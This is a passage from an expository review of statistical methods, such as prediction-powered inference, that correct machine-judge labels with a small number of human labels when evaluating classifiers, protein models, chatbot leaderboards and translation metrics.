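On MMLU, each judge answered the questions itself, and its answers replaced the answer key. The gain was below two-fold, often well below, for every pair except when the strongest judges scored Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It was below two-fold even when GPT-4 scored the weaker Llama 3 70B. On TruthfulQA, another question-answering benchmark, the gain stayed below two-fold even when the strongest model tested scored the weakest.

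MT-Bench consists of open-ended prompts. Experts voted on which of two answers was better, and the majority vote was the reference label. With GPT-4 as the judge and six models under test, the gain came close to twofold for some models but never reached it. This fits the formula, since GPT-4 agreed with the experts about 85% of the time, which at a 50% win rate gives the 1.96-fold gain in the first table.

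Letting the judge express uncertainty raised the gain for every model tested on MMLU. The researchers used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to the model's chosen answer as the machine score. The gain slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5 points less accurate than the judge. It remained below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which were slightly weaker. A version of the theorem covers such probabilities, but its limit applies only to PPI, not to every unbiased method.

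Newer judges do not necessarily come closer to the limit. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict people's votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots. Putting the study's estimates of p and q into the formula gives gains of 1.02-fold to 1.28-fold. These figures are rough, because each pair of estimates comes from about 40 to 50 votes. With win rates close to 50%, the judges agreed with people at a rate above b, so the theorem did not apply. The gains were small because the judges predicted the votes poorly.

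### Ways round the limit

A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, where ε is at most 1, the largest possible gain is 2/ε. This is a fourfold gain for a judge with half as many errors as the model, and a 20-fold gain for one with a tenth as many.

This can happen when an answer is easier to check than to produce. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared a language-model judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers. The raters had the official answers and the relevant legal documents, so they could check GPT-4o's answers reliably without legal expertise. They judged 72% of the answers correct, and the judge agreed with them 88.3% of the time. The judge therefore made 0.42 times as many errors as GPT-4o, which limits the gain to about 4.8-fold. The full counts give a ρ² of 0.57 and a gain of about 2.3-fold. In nearly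 all its errors, the judge marked correct answers wrong, but this bias does not matter for a corrected estimate.

Judging is not always easier than doing, though. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge compared two responses from a smaller model, one of them written with the help of user feedback. The judge preferred that response 87.7% of the time on queries where the judge could have improved the answer by itself, but only 72.2% on queries where it could not. If this pattern holds generally, judges are least reliable on tasks that are too hard for them, which are also the tasks where a new model is most likely to surpass them.

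A judge's accuracy also depends on whose work it is grading. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the correlation between machine and expert grades for a correct result was 0.76 on solutions written by people and 0.62 on those written by language models. By the savings formula, the largest possible gain is therefore about 2.4-fold on human solutions but 1.6-fold on model solutions. An evaluator who tested the judge only on human work would overestimate how much it could save when evaluating models.

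Specialised judges are another option where there is plenty of data to train them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that judges trained for the purpose often outperform larger, general frontier models that are only given instructions. The paper also examines whether such judges remain reliable as the models they score change, which they must if they are to help evaluate the newest models.

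Adding more judges seems to help little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority vote of 100 people. The judges tended to make the same mistakes, so the panel carried about as much information as two independent judges. On one dataset, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel.

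**Stratified sampling** divides the items into groups and corrects each group separately. A judge weaker than the model overall might still be stronger in some groups, so Dorner and colleagues calculated the judge's largest gain within each of MMLU's 57 subjects. When GPT-4 scored the stronger Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, most subjects had a larger gain than MMLU as a whole, but none reached two-fold. When Claude and Llama scored GPT-4 instead, the gain exceeded two-fold in six subjects with Claude as judge and in one with Llama. These figures exclude the variance reduction that stratifying provides even without a judge.

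**Choosing which items people label** also makes the theorem inapplicable, because it assumes a random sample. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) give each item its own probability of human labelling, higher where they expect the judge to be less accurate. They then divide each correction by that probability, which keeps the estimate unbiased. This saves the most labels when the judge's errors are concentrated on items that the evaluator can recognise in advance. If the judge is too inaccurate overall, the best policy is to have people label everything.

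**Assumptions about the judge** can replace some labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. The result is then only as reliable as the assumption, which the judge's own verdicts cannot confirm. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that when a judge compares pairs of outputs, its choices alone do not show how much of a preference reflects quality and how much reflects bias. Separating the two requires either some trusted labels or a specially designed set of comparisons.

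## Experiments on image classifiers and protein models

Boyeau and colleagues measured the savings in three experiments, on image classifiers, protein models and chatbots. Each image classifier labelled its own answers, while a separate model did the labelling in the protein experiment.

### Classifiers that label their own answers

The image test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The five classifiers were ResNets, which share one design and range in depth from 18 to 152 layers. All five were trained on ImageNet's training images, and Boyeau and colleagues estimated their accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. In each of 250 random splits, n images kept their reference labels. The machine score for every image was the classifier's confidence in its own answer.

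The corrected estimates had a lower mean squared error than reference labels alone at every n tested. The effective sample size was about 50% above n, and the confidence intervals were narrower but still reached their target coverage. By the savings formula, this gain implies a correlation of about 0.58 between a classifier's confidence and whether its answer was right. Running ResNet-101 over the images to produce the machine labels took only about four minutes on one graphics card.

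With 10,000 reference labels, the reported efficiency gain fell to 29%. The savings formula predicts most of this fall, because only four unlabelled images remained for each labelled one. Every method's intervals covered the true accuracy 93% of the time, rather than the intended 90%. The intervals were wider than necessary because the true accuracy was defined on the same 50,000 images, a fifth of which were already labelled.

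Tuned PPI also ranked the five classifiers much more accurately than untuned PPI or reference labels alone. This advantage depends partly on the ranking rule. The experimenters counted two models as tied if their intervals overlapped, so a slightly narrower interval could turn a tie into a correct ordering.

### How overconfidence enters

A classifier that is overconfident by the same amount on every image does not reduce the savings, just as a consistently generous judge does not. But giving the machine scores full weight (λ = 1) can increase the variance of the corrected estimate when confidence varies much more than accuracy. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident on half the images and 50% confident on the other half, but is right on 75% of the first half and 60% of the second. Its confidence differs by 45 points between the halves, and its accuracy by only 15. With full weight and a large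 N, the corrected estimate has 8% more variance than reference labels alone. Power tuning would choose a weight of one third and reduce the variance by about 3%. With two groups like these, full weight increases the variance whenever the gap in confidence is more than twice the gap in accuracy.

On ImageNet, tuned and untuned PPI had almost the same error, so the ResNets' confidence must have been on roughly the right scale. They had the advantage of being tested on the kind of images they were trained on. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, tried harder conditions. They evaluated CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can therefore sort images into categories without training on them, on 34 tasks. Their method is equivalent to PPI with λ = 1, and they compared three machine scores:

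- CLIP's own confidence in its answer.
- The confidence that a larger version of CLIP gives to the same answer.
- The larger version's confidence after calibration, an adjustment that aims to make answers with 80% confidence right 80% of the time.

Here is the mean squared error on six of the tasks, as a multiple of the error from reference labels alone:

| Task | Own confidence | Larger model | Larger model, calibrated |
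|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Car models | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| Tissue slides (PCam) | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Vertical position of a shape | 1.12 | 1.82 | 0.99 |

CLIP's own confidence made the estimate worse on 10 of the 34 tasks. On its best task, it cut the error to 0.63, a 1.6-fold gain, which is below the twofold limit for a judge no better than the model it evaluates. The larger model can exceed that limit and achieved a 3.7-fold gain on handwritten digits, but its raw confidence made the estimate worse on 11 tasks.

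Calibration removed nearly all the harm, leaving an increase of at most 6%. However, Fogliato and colleagues learned the calibration from labels on a random half of each dataset, which an evaluator short of labels would not have. They suggest power tuning, which needs only the n reference labels, when the quality of the machine scores is uncertain.

Neither medical task gained more than 3%, even after calibration. CLIP is a general-purpose model, and a classifier trained for each task might do better. When Fogliato and colleagues trained a final layer on each task's own data, most of their methods did better than using reference labels alone.

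An evaluator who has not yet chosen which images to label can avoid most of the risk from overconfidence by sorting the images into groups of similar confidence and sampling each group in proportion to its size. Confidence is then used only to form the groups, so it matters little if it is too high. With CLIP's own confidence, this method cut the error on ImageNet to 0.73, about as much as the correction did, and it never raised the error by more than 2% on any of the 34 tasks.

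### Protein models and an outside annotator

The protein experiment evaluated models that predict a number instead of a category. Boyeau and colleagues used one laboratory assay from ProteinGym, a collection of fitness measurements and model predictions. The assay covers 536,962 double mutations in one part of protein G. They ranked seven protein language models by the correlation between predicted and measured fitness, and used an eighth model, VESPA, as the annotator.

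Suppose that, on the standardised scale, a mutation has a measured fitness of −1.5, the model under test predicts −1.2, and VESPA predicts −0.5. The mutation's reference score is (−1.2) × (−1.5) = 1.8, and its machine score is (−1.2) × (−0.5) = 0.6. The average reference score over all mutations is the model's correlation with measured fitness, so the usual correction applies.

Tuned PPI raised the effective sample size by about 50%. With 1,000 reference labels, its ranking had about five times the correlation with the true ranking that reference labels alone gave. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the ranking from reference labels alone had a correlation of about 0.2 at most. A 50% larger sample narrows an interval by only about 18%, which suggests that the tie rule magnified the difference in correlation here too.

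Untuned PPI did worse than reference labels alone. One likely reason is that protein language models' scores resemble each other more than they resemble the laboratory results. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution, and the model under test and VESPA each have a correlation of 0.4 with measured fitness but 0.8 with each other. The machine scores then vary more than the reference scores, and the best weight for the machine scores is 0.44. In this example, tuned PPI would gain 37%, while untuned PPI, which gives the machine scores full weight, would increase the variance by 17%.

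The 50% gain may also be partly due to a weak baseline. Boyeau and colleagues compared PPI with the plain average of the n reference scores. Researchers usually calculate a correlation with the ordinary coefficient, which also adjusts for the spread of the sampled predictions and measurements. In the normal example, that adjustment alone improves the estimate as much as 64% more labels would, without any annotator. Real fitness data may behave differently, but a laboratory should compare a corrected estimate with the ordinary coefficient before attributing the reduced need for labels to the annotator.

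### Better annotators save more labels

Boyeau and colleagues repeated the protein test with other annotators and 500 reference labels. Better annotators raised the effective sample size more, but even CARP, which they call mediocre, raised it by 10%. By the savings formula, a 10% gain requires a correlation of only 0.30 between machine and reference scores, while VESPA's 50% gain requires 0.58. When an annotator's labels were unrelated to the measurements, power tuning set the weight on those labels to zero, and the result matched the one from reference labels alone.

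The two tests differed in task and metric as well as in annotator, so their similar gains do not show that self-labelling works as well as an outside annotator. Fogliato and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using both kinds of annotator on the same classifier. The outside annotator did clearly better than self-labelling on tasks it was good at and often did worse on the others.

Unlike the classifiers, most protein models in such a test output only a predicted value, which doesn't directly show which predictions are wrong. VESPA has the same limitation, but its predictions can at least differ from those of the model under test.

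Both tests cover a narrow range of models and data. The five classifiers share one design and one training set. The seven protein models were tested on a single assay of one part of one protein, so the result may not hold for other proteins or for single mutations.

### When the labelled items are not a random sample

Random sampling is harder in a laboratory than in a hidden-label experiment because biologists often prefer to measure the mutations that look most promising. Boyeau and colleagues simulated this problem on ImageNet by favouring images that ResNet-101 predicted to be in one category. Intervals meant to cover the true accuracy 90% of the time did so 50% of the time with 50 labels and 16% with 500. Coverage fell with more labels because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value.

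Coverage returned to between 91% and 94% when each labelled image was weighted by how under-represented its kind was in the sample. The weight should multiply both the reference score and the machine score on the labelled images. The formula in the paper applies it only to the reference score, which would leave a bias. Weighting also requires every item to have some chance of selection, so it does not work when a laboratory measures only its 100 most promising mutations.

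Uneven sampling can help if the evaluator controls it. *Active Testing* (2021) introduced a framework for this, and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds machine labels to it. Ideally, an item's chance of selection is proportional to the part of its error that the machine label fails to explain. Nobody knows that part before labelling the item, so a second model estimates it.

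On image classification and regression with tabular data, the combined method estimated model error more accurately than existing methods, and its intervals reached their target coverage with substantially fewer labels. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest fixed weights of 1 or ½ as simple options. If machine and reference losses vary by similar amounts, a weight of 1 helps only when the correlation between the two parts of the estimate exceeds ½, while a weight of ½ helps when it exceeds ¼.

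### Health records, molecules and other predictors

In medicine, combining a few labels with many unlabelled records predates PPI. Gronsbell and Cai (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Approaches to Efficient Evaluation of Model Prediction Performance*, evaluated classifiers that identify patients with rheumatoid arthritis or multiple sclerosis from their medical records. They used the labelled patients to calibrate each patient's estimated risk, then used those risks to estimate each classifier's accuracy on the unlabelled patients.

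Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, provide an independent test of Boyeau and colleagues' method. Three of their tasks use records from a hospital emergency department, one uses graph neural networks that predict whether a molecule inhibits the SARS coronavirus, and one uses classifiers of toxic comments. Each test had 1,000 unlabelled items. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, over 50 random splits:

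| Task | 20 labels alone | 20 labels, corrected | 100 labels alone | 100 labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or intensive care | 5.19 | 4.78 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| Return to emergency department | 5.11 | 4.70 | 1.43 | 1.42 |
| Hospital admission | 7.32 | 7.19 | 3.64 | 4.01 |
| Coronavirus inhibition | 6.11 | 4.59 | 2.04 | 1.94 |
| Toxic comments | 5.95 | 5.27 | 2.43 | 2.34 |

With 20 labels, the correction reduced the error by 11% on average, about as much as adding 25% more labels would. With 100 labels, it did not reduce the error on average. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between splits, so the clearest evidence of a benefit comes from the coronavirus task with 20 labels.

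The sampling was not fully random either, because Shanmugam and colleagues ensured that every labelled set contained both classes. Only 3% of patients returned to the emergency department, so a random sample of 20 would contain no such patient more than half the time. Requiring at least one makes returning patients too common in the labelled set, and the correction cannot remove the resulting bias.

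Their own method usually did much better. It models the scores of several classifiers together, infers a probable label for each unlabelled item, and evaluates the classifiers against those labels. With 20 reference labels, its accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 points on average. Unlike PPI, it does not guarantee an unbiased estimate. On the coronavirus task, its error was about 2.3 points with either 20 or 100 labels, and with 100, both PPI and reference labels alone were more accurate.

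There is little evidence of this kind from medical imaging beyond CLIP's two failures. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) addresses a closely related problem, combining a classifier's predictions with a limited number of costly labels on chest X-rays.

No corrected evaluations of image segmentation, object detection or speech recognition appear to exist. Segmentation should be the easiest to add, because evaluators commonly score each image by how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, then average the scores. However, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical imaging researchers are largely unaware of how the many available methods for computing ordinary confidence intervals behave.

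A plain average is not enough for evaluating detection and speech recognition. Detection metrics typically rank the detections from all images together, so a single image has no score of its own. The word error rate in speech recognition divides total errors by total words, which makes it a ratio of two averages. Zou and colleagues' influence-function method should handle that ratio. Machine labels are already available from a model that Park, Chen and Hain (2024) trained in *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, which predicts the error rate from a recording and its transcript, whichever recognition system produced the transcript.

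## Experiments on human preferences between chatbots

Most chatbot prompts have no answer key, so evaluators often ask people which of two answers they prefer. Nearly all the experiments below use votes from Chatbot Arena (since renamed Arena) as the reference labels. Visitors to the website enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one.

### Bradley-Terry scores and their correction

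Each vote compares two models, but a leaderboard needs one score per model. The Bradley-Terry model, which chess federations also use, gives each model a score ζ and assumes that

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(ζ_A − ζ_B))

Only differences between scores matter, so the evaluator can fix one score at 0. If A scores 0, B scores 0.5 and C scores 1.5, B beats A in 62% of votes, C beats B in 73%, and C beats A in 82%. The last figure follows from the scores even if nobody has compared C with A.

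The evaluator fits the scores by minimizing the average loss across votes. The loss for each vote is the negative logarithm of the probability, computed from the scores, that the actual winner would win. With the scores above, a win for C over A has a loss of 0.20, while a win for A over C has a loss of 1.70.

Boyeau and colleagues bring in the judge by correcting this loss:

corrected loss = (1/n) Σ (loss on human vote − λ × loss on judge's choice) + (λ/N) Σ loss on judge's choice

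The left-hand sum runs over the n comparisons with a human vote, and the right-hand sum over the N without one.

With only two models, minimising the corrected loss is the same as correcting the win rate. Suppose people prefer B in 60 of 100 comparisons, while the judge prefers B in 70 of the same 100 and in 66% of a large pool without human votes. The sample seems to have favoured B slightly. With λ = 0.5, the corrected win rate is 60 + 0.5 × (66 − 70) = 58%, which puts B's score 0.32 above A's, compared with 0.41 using the human votes alone.

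### How many votes a judge saves

Boyeau and colleagues tested machine-labelled evaluation on 16,000 Arena votes between 20 models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. GPT-4o-mini read the same answers as the voters and picked the more useful one. In a hidden-label experiment, the corrected scores had an effective sample size 20 to 25% larger than the number of human votes used, so an evaluator could use 17 to 20% fewer votes. The 90% intervals contained the true scores 90% of the time. They also tried other judges with 200 votes, or about 20 per model, and the gain in effective sample size ranged from 20 to 35%.

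That is roughly half of what the same method gained on image classifiers and protein models. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, found even smaller savings on an older set of 33,000 Arena votes. They estimated the win rate between two models at a time, using the same correction under its older name, control variates. Besides GPT-4, their judges were reward models, which are small models trained to score how much people will like an answer. The table gives averages over all pairs of models with at least 100 votes, with the savings converted into gains in effective sample size:

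| Judge | Votes saved | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 9% |
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 12% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 14% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 21% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 33% |

For each of the 20 models, the researchers fine-tuned a separate judge on Arena votes comparing the other 19, so no judge had trained on votes about the model it was helping to evaluate. A platform with a large archive of votes could therefore use it to reduce the number of new votes needed to evaluate its next model. Fine-tuning tripled Skywork's savings in votes, a much larger improvement than switching from a 2-billion-parameter reward model to GPT-4.

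Zhou and colleagues calculated these savings from ρ², then checked them by redrawing the votes 1,000 times. The measured error matched the prediction almost exactly. Win rates estimated from the judges' choices alone were far off, even with GPT-4 or the fine-tuned Skywork as judge.

### Why the savings are small

Agreement rates make judges sound more useful than they are. If two models are evenly matched and the judge picks each equally often, ρ² is (2 × agreement rate − 1)², and the savings formula gives these gains for a large pool:

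| Agreement with voters | ρ² | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 4% |
| 70% | 0.16 | 19% |
| 80% | 0.36 | 56% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 178% |

Judges on Arena data tend to be near the top of this table. A Llama 3 8B judge in *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) agreed with 62.9% of votes, and GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% in a study described below.

Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among voters. Suppose 75% of people would prefer one answer in every comparison and 25% the other. The best possible judge would always pick the majority's favourite, yet it would agree with only 75% of votes and gain 33%. It is hard to tell how much Arena's voters disagree, because most prompts receive a single vote. The 33,000 votes that Zhou and colleagues used cover about 27,000 prompts.

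The models are also closely matched. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) covers 46 models in a newer Arena dataset. In an average pair, the model with more wins won only 63.7% of the votes. Knowing which model is better is therefore little help in predicting a particular vote, and a useful judge has to pick up on differences between individual answers.

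Boyeau and colleagues point to earlier work showing that language-model judges favour certain styles and certain models. A fixed preference for one model does no harm, since the correction removes it. But a preference for long answers helps one model on some prompts and the other model on others. This makes the judge a better predictor of votes if voters like long answers just as much, but adds variation unrelated to the votes if the judge favours them more than voters do.

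One comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests that machine judges resemble each other more than they resemble people. When the same three reward models predicted GPT-4's choices instead of human votes, the savings rose for all three, from 10.6% to 22.8% for GRM-2B. GPT-4 may favor the same responses as the reward models, or its choices may be more consistent than those of many different people.

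### Using only some of the judge's choices

A judge may predict votes well on some prompts and badly on others. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes filtered PPI, which uses the judge's choices only where they are likely to be informative.

Suppose half of all comparisons are about code and half are casual conversation, and the two models are evenly matched on both. The judge agrees with voters 80% of the time on code but only 50% of the time on conversation, which is no better than chance. Using all the judge's choices gives a ρ² of 0.09 and a gain of 10%. If the evaluator treats the judge's choices on conversation as neutral, ρ² rises to 0.18 and the gain to 22%. The estimate remains unbiased as long as the evaluator fixes this filter in advance and applies it to comparisons both with and without votes.

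Xu and Sun tested the method on the win rate of GPT-4-1106-Preview, a late-2023 version of GPT-4, against all other models. It had won 76.0% of its 5,360 Arena comparisons, excluding ties. The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with 72.05% of those votes, less than the 76.0% it would have matched by always picking GPT-4-1106-Preview. The correlation between the judge's labels and the human votes was only 0.18, so even with unlimited machine labels, the ordinary correction could increase the effective sample size by only 3%.

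For the filter, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether GPT-5.2 and the voter would agree, using the text of the prompt and the two answers. One version used word frequencies and another used sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. They then drew 100 to 500 comparisons with votes and 1,000 or 2,000 without, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination. In every setting, filtered PPI had clearly lower error than the votes alone, untuned PPI and tuned PPI. Tuned PPI barely improved on the votes alone.

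Training the filter also requires human votes. If these are additional to the n votes in the estimate, the evaluator has to pay for them too, which reduces the saving. A platform with old votes can avoid this expense by training the filter on them, as it could with fine-tuning.

An evaluator can also adjust the judge's choices instead of discarding some of them. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* recalibrates the Llama judge's probabilities using 47 simple features. These include the lengths of the prompt and answers and the names of the two models, so the recalibration directly targets the judge's length and model preferences.

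### From scores to rank sets

Readers of a leaderboard mostly look at the ranks, which remain uncertain when the scores have wide intervals. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) therefore calculates a rank set for each model, which is the range of positions consistent with the data. If 12 models compete and one of them is clearly worse than two others and clearly better than seven, its rank set runs from 3 to 5. With enough data, the rank sets together contain the true ranking with a probability the evaluator chooses. The method uses each model's average win rate against the others, so it does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score explains every match-up.

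The experiment covered 12 models, with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges. Each of its 1,000 repetitions drew 6,336 comparisons and kept the human votes on a small part of them, usually 990, or 15 for each pair of models. The true ranking was unknown, so the rank sets were checked for overlap with those from all 6,336 human votes.

Rank sets from a judge alone were narrow and usually wrong. When GPT-4 supplied all the labels, seven of the 12 models, including the top two, had a different most likely position from the one based on human votes. Adding the 990 human votes reduced that number to three. Combining those votes with labels from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus gave a better balance between narrow rank sets and overlap with the full human result than the 990 votes alone, but adding GPT-3.5's labels did not.

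Rank sets can be uncomfortably wide on real leaderboards. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites Arena's mathematics leaderboard from October 2026, where the top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29.

### When the platform chooses which models to compare

The experiments so far draw votes at random, but platforms usually collect them adaptively. A platform may show new models more often to rank them quickly, or strong models more often to keep visitors happy. The comparisons with votes are then no longer a random sample of the match-ups the evaluator cares about, so ordinary PPI loses its guarantee.

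Sargent and colleagues' method, PP-Rank, corrects for uneven sampling of pairs by weighting each human vote by one over the probability that the platform would pick that pair. If a pair had a 2% chance of selection, each vote on it counts as 50. Large weights make the estimate noisy, but a good judge reduces that noise because the weights apply only to the judge's prediction errors.

They tested it on 10 models that had answered about 64,000 prompts, with the average of 10 machine judges as the machine label. Each trial had 10,000 votes and another 30,000 prompts with only machine labels. Their main selection rule picked two of the five apparently best models 90% of the time and a random pair otherwise. They then calculated 90% intervals for all 45 differences between models' scores:

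| Rule for choosing pairs | Lowest coverage, PPI++ | Lowest coverage, PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the top five | 0% | 88% |
| Mostly close match-ups | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's published 2024 rule | 86% | 87% |
| A variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 17% | 88% |

PPI++ did well only under the 2024 rule, which spreads votes almost evenly. PP-Rank also reduced the mean squared error by 30 to 36% compared with human votes weighted in the same way without a judge. Random pairs and human votes alone identified the best of the 10 models with confidence in 38% of trials. Choosing pairs adaptively raised this to 52%, and adding the judge raised it to 74%.

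However, the "human" votes in this test came from a reward model. It always gives the same verdict on the same two answers, and machine judges probably predict it better than they predict people. The coverage results should carry over to real voters, because they depend on how the platform chose the pairs, but the gains in precision will probably be smaller.

Sargent and colleagues also prove that a platform cannot phase out human votes on a pair and still estimate its win rate at the usual speed, unless the judge predicts every vote perfectly. A good judge does let the platform show expensive models less often. In a fully simulated test, this cut the cost of running the models by 53% with an ideal judge, 14% with a mediocre one and almost nothing with a useless one.

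A language model can also reduce the number of human votes needed by choosing the prompts, while people still decide which model wins. In Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' method, Gemini 3.6 Flash favours prompts on which it expects a decisive preference. The method also saves votes by ranking models with a sorting algorithm, which compares only as many pairs as it needs, and by stopping votes on a pair once the winner is clear. The stopping rule works like a bet. A stake of 1 on model B might grow by half with each vote for B and shrink by half with each vote for A. When the stake reaches 20, as it would after eight straight votes for B, the evaluator declares B the winner, with at most a 5% chance of error.

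On the 46 Arena models, this method needed 9.7% of the available votes. The resulting ranking agreed with 61.0% of all votes, compared with 62.6% for a Bradley-Terry ranking that used every vote. The choice of prompts seems to have contributed little, because the chosen prompts beat random ones in only 57% of head-to-head trials. Most of the reduction in votes probably came from comparing fewer pairs and stopping early.

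### Ranking a model before anyone has voted on it

A new model has no votes at all on the day of its release. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, estimate its Bradley-Terry score from judges' choices alone, using past votes on older models to learn how each judge differs from people. Their method, ANCHOR, assumes that

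P(judge prefers the new model to model j) = σ( c × (ζ_new − ζ_j) + h )

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The number c measures how strongly the judge responds to differences that matter to people, and h is its bias towards features of the answers, such as length and formatting. Once past data have fixed c and h, the judge's choices reveal the new model's score. On Arena data, ANCHOR estimated scores with a smaller error than competing methods and, on average, gave narrower intervals.

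This only works if c and h stay the same for the new model. If the judge favours the new model for a reason that the measured features do not capture, the model's score will be too high, and there are no votes to check it against. The judge for the Remote Labor Index, tuned on four older models, overrated two newer ones in this way. Even if c and h do stay the same, extra machine labels cannot remove the uncertainty in the older models' scores, because those scores come from a limited number of human votes.

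### What a corrected preference score leaves out

The correction makes a judge's choices match people's votes on average, whatever qualities the voters prefer. Suppose voters prefer a fluent answer with a wrong date to a clumsy one with the right date, and the judge detects the mistake and picks the clumsy answer. The correction treats that choice as an error and moves the score towards the fluent answer. A better corrected estimate would then measure people's preference for the wrong answer more precisely. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may also need to consider accuracy, fairness, bias and toxicity, especially in high-stakes uses.

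Bradley-Terry scores are also relative. A model can rank first even if all its answers contain serious mistakes, as long as its rivals' answers are worse. The scores depend on who votes and what they ask. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, which may be very different from the tasks a hospital or law firm needs done, and Chatzi and colleagues warn that some voters may have a financial reason to favour a model. To measure correctness, an evaluator needs reference labels from people who have checked the answers.

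## Experiments on translation, search and question answering

People who rate translations usually score each system's output separately, rather than comparing two answers directly as chatbot voters do. Researchers then compare two systems by subtracting one average score from the other. Gao and colleagues tested corrected versions of this comparison on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine-translation conference that runs competitions between systems. Each dataset covers one language pair and contains 1,098 to 1,955 source texts, with translations from 11 to 17 systems. Every translation has human scores and scores from 25 to 35 automatic metrics.

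### Correcting the difference between two translation systems

The evaluator corrects the gap between two systems in the same way as a single score. Suppose system A leads by 2 points when people rate both systems' translations of 100 texts. A's lead on a metric is 3 points for those texts and 4 points for 800 others. With λ = 0.5, A's corrected lead is 2 + 0.5 × (4 − 3) = 2.5 points.

For every pair of systems, Gao and colleagues kept the human scores on 20 to 200 texts, hid them on 800 more, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. Without correction, 95% intervals from GEMBA, which prompts a language model to grade translations, contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. On the Czech–Ukrainian dataset, a test using only MetricX, a neural network trained on human ratings, detected some real differences less often with 880 texts than a test using human scores did with 80.

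The corrected intervals had close to 95% coverage and were consistently but only slightly narrower than those from human scores alone. MetricX explained about 12% of the variation in human score differences on the Czech–Ukrainian dataset. That narrows the interval by about 6% under the savings formula when people have rated 80 texts.

### How many human scores each metric saves

Gao and colleagues call the average squared correlation between human and metric score differences the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio, because it approximates the share of human scores that a metric saves. These are the ratios for some well-known metrics, as percentages:

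| Metric | English–German | English–Russian | Chinese–English | English–Chinese | Japanese–English | Czech–Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (best version) | 15.5 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
| COMET | 14.0 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 14.9 | 9.6 | 11.2 |
| BLEURT-20 | 10.2 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.1 |
| CometKiwi | 10.1 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 18.6 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| GEMBA | – | – | – | 9.0 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
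| chrF | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| BLEU | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

The top four metrics are neural networks trained on human ratings. BLEU and chrF are older metrics that count the words or characters a translation shares with a reference translation. BLEU was the standard metric for many years, but it would save at most about one human score in 23.

The ratio is a theoretical quantity, so Gao and colleagues also counted how many human scores an evaluator would need to detect each difference 80% of the time, with and without each metric. Across metrics, the number of scores saved correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset.

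A metric that ranks systems well does not necessarily save many human scores. On Japanese–English, GEMBA came third of 35 metrics on soft pairwise accuracy, a standard measure of how well a metric reproduces human comparisons between whole systems, but only 16th on the saving ratio. A metric needs good averages to rank systems, but to save human scores it must detect which texts one system handles better than the other.

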